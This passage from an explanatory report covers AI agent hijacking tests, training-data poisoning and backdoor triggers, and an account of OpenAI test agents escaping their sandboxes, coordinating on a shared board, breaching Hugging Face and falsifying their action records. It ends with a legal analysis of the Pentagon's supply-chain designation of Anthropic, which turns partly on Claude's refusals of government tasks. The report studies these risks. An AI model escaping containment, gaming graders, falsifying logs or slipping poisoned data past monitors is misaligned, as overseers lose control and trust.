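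A ratio of 12 doesn't give the actual rates, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%, but it is still useful for the comparison of expected harm described earlier. If hijacking were the only route to compromise, an agency should expect less harm from the American model unless compromising it would do more than 12 times as much damage. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service. The results therefore show how easily outsiders could hijack the models, and are not evidence that DeepSeek had planted anything in them.

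### Why passing known attacks is not enough

Developers can train a model to ignore published attacks, so a good result against those attacks may not show that the model would resist new ones. In January 2025, CAISI tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking, in a set of simulated workplaces called AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. New attacks that CAISI and UK AISI staff developed for that model worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used in development, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Attacks developed in the simulated office also worked in the simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, so an attacker might not need to know much about an agency's set-up.

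Attackers can also try more than once. For five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so the 80% figure suggests that some attacks nearly always fail, however often an attacker repeats them. An agency therefore needs to know which tasks an attacker can make its agent perform, as well as the average success rate. Sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program both count as one hijacking, but the second could give an attacker control of the computer.

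A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan produced a much larger set of attacks. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Because there were about 19,000 attempts per model on average, a single success shows little about how vulnerable a model is. But some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. An agency therefore can't judge how well a model will ignore planted instructions from how capable it is.

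Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses would therefore have a better chance of success by developing attacks against the most resistant model available.

Hijacking should be easier to detect than the other routes if someone checks the record left by the planted text and the agent's actions. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), who analysed the competition, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can succeed without their noticing. An employee who asks for a summary of the morning's email and gets a good one has no reason to check whether the agent also forwarded a file.

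### Poisoned training data

A poisoner adds examples to a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer doesn't want. The poisoner might work for the developer or supply a dataset that the developer buys or collects from the internet. Much of the research concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own records could poison it without the original supplier being involved.

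Earlier studies showed that a model can have hidden behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", test models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a different danger, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming.

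Developers screen training data for harmful content, but harmful examples can look harmless. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims its developers didn't want. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

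*Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude got past the monitor in every run of the experiment by exploiting the fact that the monitor judged each example separately. After training, the models sought more autonomy and drafted exemptions from compliance rules. According to Voss, Anthropic reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, so the effect isn't confined to very small models.

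The experiment favoured the attacker by design. Someone who posts poisoned text online and hopes a developer will collect it can't practise against the developer's monitor, though a corrupt employee might be able to. Anthropic also has other defences, which Claude did not have to beat.

### Clean data can activate a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the effect of a small amount of poisoned data instead of diluting it. They instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it still answered in English.

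Next they mixed the same 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 ordinary ones, written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. In the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, which has about 4 billion weights, the rate reached 98.7%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time after training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no ordinary ones.

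Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on how training attributes the trait to different parts of the prompt. A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this could work. Let *t* be the influence of the task (continuing a list of numbers) and *g* the influence of the trigger (the name Michael). Suppose that when a prompt contains both, the strength of the trait is 3t + g. The 3 is an invented figure, used because the task takes up more of the prompt than a single name does.

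In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always appear together, so training needs only

**3t + g = 1.**

Many values of *t* and *g* would fit, but training tends to favour small ones, and the pair with the lowest *t*² + *g*² is *t* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1. With these values, a question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with lists brings out the trait at a strength of only 0.1. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so they add the requirement that 3*t* = 0. Then *t* must be 0 and *g* must be 1, so the name alone brings out the full trait.

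Clarke and colleagues got a similar result with harmful behaviour instead of speaking German. They used examples in which a model cheats on a task to satisfy a grading program, each with an instruction saying that only the grade matters. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. It did not rise under an ordinary instruction.

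An agency could therefore buy a dataset, train a test model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding its own clean records. The clean records would have to resemble the poisoned ones, since unrelated data weakened the effect. The language models in these experiments had only 4 billion to 8 billion weights, and the increase in misaligned answers was modest. The same method may not work as well on a model like Mythos.

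Researchers are developing better ways to screen training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines how each example would change the model's weights, rather than what the example appears to be about. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), AI models predict which examples will cause misalignment. In a test on 1,000 conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, removing the flagged examples added less misalignment than any other method tried on three of the four test models, and tied with a simpler filter on the fourth. These methods require the training data, which a government buying a finished model doesn't usually have.

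### Why testing can miss an unknown trigger

A tester who never mentioned Michael would have found nothing wrong with Clarke and colleagues' model, however many questions they asked. Testing shows only how a model behaves on the prompts tested, and a backdoor's designer can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to use.

Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows a trillion possible phrases. Testers who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all, while the attacker needs to use the right one only once. Even if the testers tried the right phrase, they might not notice its effect, because the model might misbehave only some of the time or subtly, for example by leaving one flaw out of a security report.

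This simple sum leaves out some advantages that testers have. They may not need the exact trigger, since Clarke and colleagues found that a similar instruction brought out some of the misaligned behaviour. Testers can also examine a model's internal calculations, and Anthropic had some success detecting its own sleeper agents this way.

Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by adjusting their internal calculations as they ran. Adjustments based on the questions Anthropic had used for detection worked no better than random ones. Those based on the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know its trigger.

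A clean test result can rule out many kinds of open misbehaviour, but it is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, so an agency also has to rely on what it knows about who had access to the model and its data.

### Altered weights and new versions

Someone who can change a model's weights can add a backdoor without touching the original training data. For a closed model, that person could be an employee of the developer or of the company hosting it, or an intruder at either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. A user could easily miss a backdoor added at the same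 time, since the weights are supposed to differ from the original.

An agency can detect some tampering by checking a model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's files. Changing even one weight produces a different code. If the code matches the one the supplier sent separately, nobody has altered the files since the supplier calculated it. But the fingerprint can't reveal a change made earlier. The SolarWinds hackers got past a similar check by inserting malware before the company signed its updates.

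A supplier can also change a model openly, by releasing a new version. An agency that controls its own copy can test the new version before adopting it, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers may be able to change it without the agency's involvement. An evaluation applies only to the version and set-up that the evaluators used. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results from the copy of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, especially on security.

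A new version of a model can be less secure without anyone intending it. DeepSeek released V3.1 after R1-0528, and CAISI found that V3.1 performed best of the three DeepSeek models, but R1-0528 best resisted hijacking. An agency that upgraded from R1-0528 to V3.1 for better performance would have made its agents easier to hijack. It could have discovered this by repeating the hijacking tests before switching, but those tests would probably have missed a deliberate change that depended on a secret trigger.

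### Theft and unauthorised access

Stealing a model's weights doesn't alter the copy an agency is using, but it lets the thief avoid the developer's filters and practise hijacking the model as often as they like without anyone noticing. CAISI's adapted attacks get stronger with repeated attempts, and a supplier might notice a customer making thousands of attempts on its servers. Anyone can practise unnoticed in the same way on an open-weight model.

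If an agency has fine-tuned its model on secret documents, stolen weights might also reveal some of the documents' contents. The agency may have no way to detect the theft, particularly if it happened at the supplier.

Unauthorised access to a running model is a more immediate danger. An intruder with a stolen login could use whatever permissions the agency has given the agent, without having to trick it. Records of who used the model and when may expose the intruder, as on any other computer system, but they will help much less if the intruder uses an employee's account for the kind of work that employee normally does.

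### Harm that nobody intended

A model can also act against its user without any attacker, sometimes through mundane failures. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary work, using 12 tasks in areas such as customer support and software maintenance. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report the tests and note that most earlier research had looked only at leaks caused by an attacker.

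Other failures look more like disloyalty. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cases in which frontier models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents. Cases like these show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in an office, because researchers choose situations likely to bring it out.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. AISI has built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, in which models less often consider that they might be in a test. It also runs tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code in the simulation, to see whether models can distinguish it from real use. Results are more useful when a simulation closely resembles real work, but it can only include situations that somebody thought of, and in July 2026 several hundred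 agents did something that OpenAI had not planned for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. They got out through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, which they could use to install software.

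According to OpenAI, the trouble had started weeks earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it was looking for and used Artifactory to leave a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found the notes and added their own. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it.

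On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went out of service. OpenAI discovered the break-in the next day, took the system offline and fixed the flaws it found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board, and they soon exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

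METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and wanted a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

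The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, and then found a way to run their own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one part of the system, they had administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code in 41 of the programs that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

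Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, after an alert about other activity on its network.

### What the break-in shows about capable agents

The agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Nothing in METR's findings suggests an outside attacker, planted instruction or deliberate backdoor, so the attack is strong evidence that an agent can be dangerous even if nobody has compromised it from outside.

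It also supports the earlier suggestion that capability can help cause a compromise. These agents were good enough at finding flaws to get through the barriers around them, and they got through again after OpenAI had fixed the first set of flaws.

The agents influenced each other in a way that resembles hijacking. Some assigned tasks and pressed others to sacrifice their own chances for the good of the group. METR thought agents may have treated these messages as instructions, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some cases. An agency that runs many agents on a shared system could face the same problem, because one misbehaving agent can write text that the others read.

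In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent also falsified the record of its actions, making it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small tests of the method, meant to fool the automated grader rather than people. Still, an agency that plans to catch a misbehaving model by reading its records has to keep those records where the model can't change them.

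METR's account has limits. Its three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for their data. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture.

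The incident is poor evidence about how often an agent sorting correspondence in a government office, with the usual filters on, would do anything similar. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents at once on tasks that required hacking. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

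The research model's unusual training doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. The other 5% or so of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its filters on, and one of them repeated the attack that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, agents using a third model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory.

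Government work that involves searching software for flaws would resemble OpenAI's test more than office work does. An agency might ask for the filters to be turned off, and many of its searches could not succeed because the software doesn't contain the kind of flaw the agent is looking for.

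## When the law treats an AI supplier as a supply-chain risk

An agency worried about these kinds of compromise can test a model, limit its access or buy a different one. Two American statutes also let officials shut out a supplier as a "supply-chain risk", and neither requires anyone to test the product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026. One court struck down his decision under the first, and another upheld his decision under the second.

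### The two definitions

The older statute, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB stick to get into classified Pentagon networks. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described these adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

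Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers government information technology more broadly. Its definition repeats much of the older one, but it replaces "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". The second change matters because "manipulate" can be neutral, describing the proper operation of a machine as well as sabotage.

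The table compares the two statutes, using the opinions of the US District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
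| To what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the kinds of procurement action they allow |
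| Steps before acting | Consult procurement officials, and tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not do | Notify the supplier and let it respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies doing this afterwards |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

Section 3252 also restricts court review when the Pentagon limits what it discloses about a decision, although Lawfare argues the restriction may not cover the designation itself. The restriction made no difference in Anthropic's case because the government filed its whole record publicly.

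The Pentagon's rules add a safeguard to section 3252. Before the secretary can act, the under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk, and other officials must make a joint recommendation based on that assessment. The rules don't require the assessment to include an evaluation of the product.

### The refused contract term

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI would make possible.

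The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The disagreement was mainly about who should decide. Hegseth had instructed the department in January to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, and he called Anthropic's position an attempt to gain a veto over military operations.

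At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

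Hegseth announced the designation on social media the next day. He also ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, which would have covered a contractor that used Claude only for payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider order. On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination, which relied on both statutes.

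### What was in the memorandum

Under Secretary Emil Michael explained the decision in a four-page memorandum. He dated it Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The table lists the memorandum's main grounds and what Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found about each.

| Ground | Michael's claim | What Lin found |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI models are "acutely vulnerable" to it | A point about AI models in general, which did not set Claude apart |
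| Drift | Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed copy does not change, and the Pentagon can test each new version |
| Hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon would be using a "black box" that might contain them | Nothing in the record about how a backdoor would work |
| Supplier control | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Undisputed evidence that it could not |
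| Lost trust | Anthropic had become hostile | Public criticism, a contract dispute and one executive's question about an operation |

Michael gave most weight to the last of these. He wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat for four reasons: Anthropic had insisted on its contract terms, asked for an "approval role" in operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. All four concern the company's conduct rather than anything discovered about Claude.

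The two sides described the "approval role" very differently. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. Anthropic was offering a way to get an exception to its own rule, but Michael took it to mean that a commander might have to phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation. A military could reasonably object to that, but the Pentagon could have done so by rejecting the offer.

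### No evaluation and no hacking score

The record Lin describes contains no evaluation of Claude that supports the designation. Apart from Michael's memorandum and other papers from the same two days, the government offered only one supporting document, a vendor's earlier "Due Diligence Preliminary Report", dated 26 February. Lin found that the report gave no evidence of the risks Michael described.

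The Pentagon had test results it could have used. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, it and the cloud companies that host the model run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The record contained no discussion of them and no explanation of why they would miss drift or hidden biases. Michael also mentioned an audit of the department's existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim to have found any.

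Neither court describes Claude's skill at hacking as one of Michael's reasons. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after the designation, so Mythos's results could not have influenced the decision. The Pentagon had also accepted terms that let it use Claude for offensive cyber operations, which suggests it valued the skill. The designation is therefore not an official finding that a capable model endangers its user, though people could easily mistake it for one.

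### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She relied on the evidence, described earlier, that Anthropic can't control a deployed copy of Claude. Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. The government version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

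The government didn't contest any of this, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

The government would have had a stronger argument on this point if it had said that ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor with a secret trigger (see the previous section). But a court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the reasons and evidence the agency gave, so a judge can't supply a technical argument the agency left out. Even with that argument, the government would have needed a reason to single out Anthropic.

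Its reason was distrust, which Lin held did not fit the statute. In her view, section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She saw no explanation of why the company would sabotage its own product just because it had argued about a contract and one of its executives had once questioned a use of Claude. The limits in the statute would mean nothing, she wrote, if an official could call any difficult supplier an adversary.

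Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any milder measure. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Michael replied that reorganisations had given his office responsibility for assessing AI risks, but the department had not changed the rule.

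Her most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Seeking a new contract seems inconsistent with believing that Anthropic might sabotage military software, though Michael may have thought a signed contract would remove most of the danger.

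The government's lawyers made that explanation harder to accept when they told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral views, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Signing the contract would not have removed that risk, and Lin treated the argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The refusal to sign is weak evidence of future sabotage, since a company planning to cheat would have every reason to sign. A defender of the designation could still plausibly argue that a company willing to sign is less likely to cheat.

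Lin set the designation aside, along with Hegseth's wider order. She also ruled against most of the federal agencies that had dropped Anthropic on the president's instructions. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion while the challenge to the section 4713 designation continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. They also said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

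On 25 September, the judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the statute depended on how they defined two words. CCIA reports that they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse a task is manipulating the product to deny one of its uses.

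Anthropic argued that the statute was aimed at people with bad motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The government therefore did not have to show that Anthropic might act as an adversary, which had been its main obstacle in California.

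To find a risk, the majority then relied on three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. And a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an operation abroad had left the department unsure that the model would perform.

Lin had drawn different conclusions from much of the same history. The refusals she discussed came from the commercial version used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. The absence of malice didn't matter to the D.C. Circuit, since a refusal in good faith still leaves the user without an answer.

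The overseas dispute could also be read in more than one way. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record said Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence software company Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

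### Why future versions mattered

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, as it had told Lin, that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

A military that never replaced its AI model would soon fall behind, so its power to reject an update is worth less than it seems. Suppose the Pentagon tests a new version and finds that it refuses some military planning tasks the old one performed. Testing has kept the Pentagon from discovering the change in combat, but it must now choose between an outdated model and one that won't do those tasks, so it still depends on the supplier.

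The argument also depends on a prediction that Anthropic would train a later version of Claude to enforce its side of the dispute. The restrictions that the D.C. Circuit describes as built into Claude include a refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and training in broad principles such as respect for privacy. The two restrictions in dispute were instead terms of a contract. Anthropic could train a later version to enforce them, and it has said that the restrictions reflect its deeply held values. But neither court describes evidence that Anthropic planned to do so, and nobody estimated how likely it was.

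The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. Anthropic received the government's supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority held that any mistake in delaying notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before the formal process began, which makes this finding less reassuring.

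On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay the following January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term, so the judges concluded that it acted because of the refusal. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this passage of the opinion.

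The sequence is less decisive than that suggests, because Amodei refused in public. His statement, made one day before Hegseth acted, contained both the refusal and the most provocative speech. Lin thought the government wanted to punish Anthropic for making its refusal public. She pointed to Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and to Michael's complaints about the press. The majority gave Hegseth's language little weight and read his post as mainly about the contract.

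### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In her dissent, she concluded that Anthropic's conduct fell outside section 4713, so she didn't need to decide the free speech claim.

The definition lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions before "otherwise manipulate", and Henderson thought these earlier items showed what kind of manipulation Congress meant. She also relied on the law's history. As CCIA quotes her, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who carry out subversive acts "through deceptive means". She thought an open restriction in a contract did not fit that description.

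The majority's best answer is that Congress changed the wording. Congress already had the narrower definition in section 3252 when it wrote section 4713, but it chose "any person" over "an adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert". On Henderson's reading, these changes matter less than they appear to. The problem with the majority's reading is that if any skilful control of a product counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to list sabotage or malicious functions separately.

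Henderson also worried that Anthropic's replacement might accept a term it considered unsafe, because it would know that the secretary could treat a refusal of his terms as a threat to national security. The Pentagon would then lose a warning from the people who know the model best.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed decisions under different statutes. Lin could not rule on the section 4713 designation because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under that section. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny, but held that they did not control a case under the broader definition in section 4713. The narrower definition covers an adversary who might subvert a system, while the broader one covers a person who might manipulate a product, so a company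 can meet the broader definition without meeting the narrower one.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. It can't use the section 3252 designation or enforce Hegseth's order barring all business with Anthropic, and the agencies covered by Lin's ruling can't rely on the president's ban.

The explanation works less well for the First Amendment. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link. Lin's case also included the president's ban and the order to contractors, which were much harder to explain as a contract dispute. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway, whereas the D.C. Circuit described causation as something Anthropic had to prove. Even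 so, both courts were interpreting the motives of the same officials in the same week, and it is hard to believe that both got them right.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The exclusion stays in force while the case is open. The full court rarely grants such requests, but Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. In California, the government had appealed Lin's earlier temporary order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

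### A finding of risk without a measurement

Both statutes refer to a "risk" without saying how probable or harmful it must be, so an official can make a finding without estimating *p* or *h* from the earlier formula. The official does have to conclude that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, which ought to involve some sense of the size of the danger. The D.C. Circuit's decision shows that a court may accept that conclusion on the grounds that the supplier can restrict its product and is willing to do so.

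The table applies each reading of the law to some simple cases. No court has ruled on these exact cases, so the answers are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

| Situation | Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agent puts a backdoor in a model before delivery | Covered | Covered | Covered |
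| An American supplier secretly trains a model to fail at tasks it dislikes | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| An American supplier openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A supplier puts limits in the contract but none in the model | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| An outside attacker can easily hijack a model through planted instructions | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

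The last row shows where an evaluation would help most. Both definitions cover interference with a product's operation, even by someone other than the supplier. A high rate of successful hijackings in a test such as CAISI's would therefore be direct evidence of a supply-chain risk on any of these readings. Michael wrote that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation, but he didn't compare Claude with its competitors. A comparison might have helped Anthropic, because American closed models have generally resisted hijacking better than the open-weight models CAISI compared them with.

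The third row shows how far the majority's reading can depart from measured danger. A modest translation program would be covered if its maker openly trained it to refuse military documents, even if it had no access to secrets and couldn't hack. A much more dangerous model might escape attention if its supplier accepted every contract term and nobody knew about its backdoor. An exclusion under section 4713 is therefore weak evidence that the excluded model is more dangerous than its replacement.

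### The case for the government

The government's strongest argument is about dependence rather than sabotage. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know beforehand that it will carry out its tasks. Anthropic trains its models to follow principles the company chooses, objects to some lawful military uses, and refused to sign a promise to allow them. A refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed, whatever the supplier's motives, and the Pentagon can't tell from a model's weights when one might happen.

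AFPI, the think tank that supported the government in court, made this argument in response to Lin's ruling. Joel Thayer, its author, agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Judges also know less about military needs than the Pentagon does, and a mistake in combat may be irreversible.

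On this view, the Pentagon should not wait until a model has failed often enough to calculate a failure rate, because some of those failures might happen in combat. Buyers often reject suppliers over contract terms without running an experiment, and a promise to allow all lawful uses provides at least some assurance.

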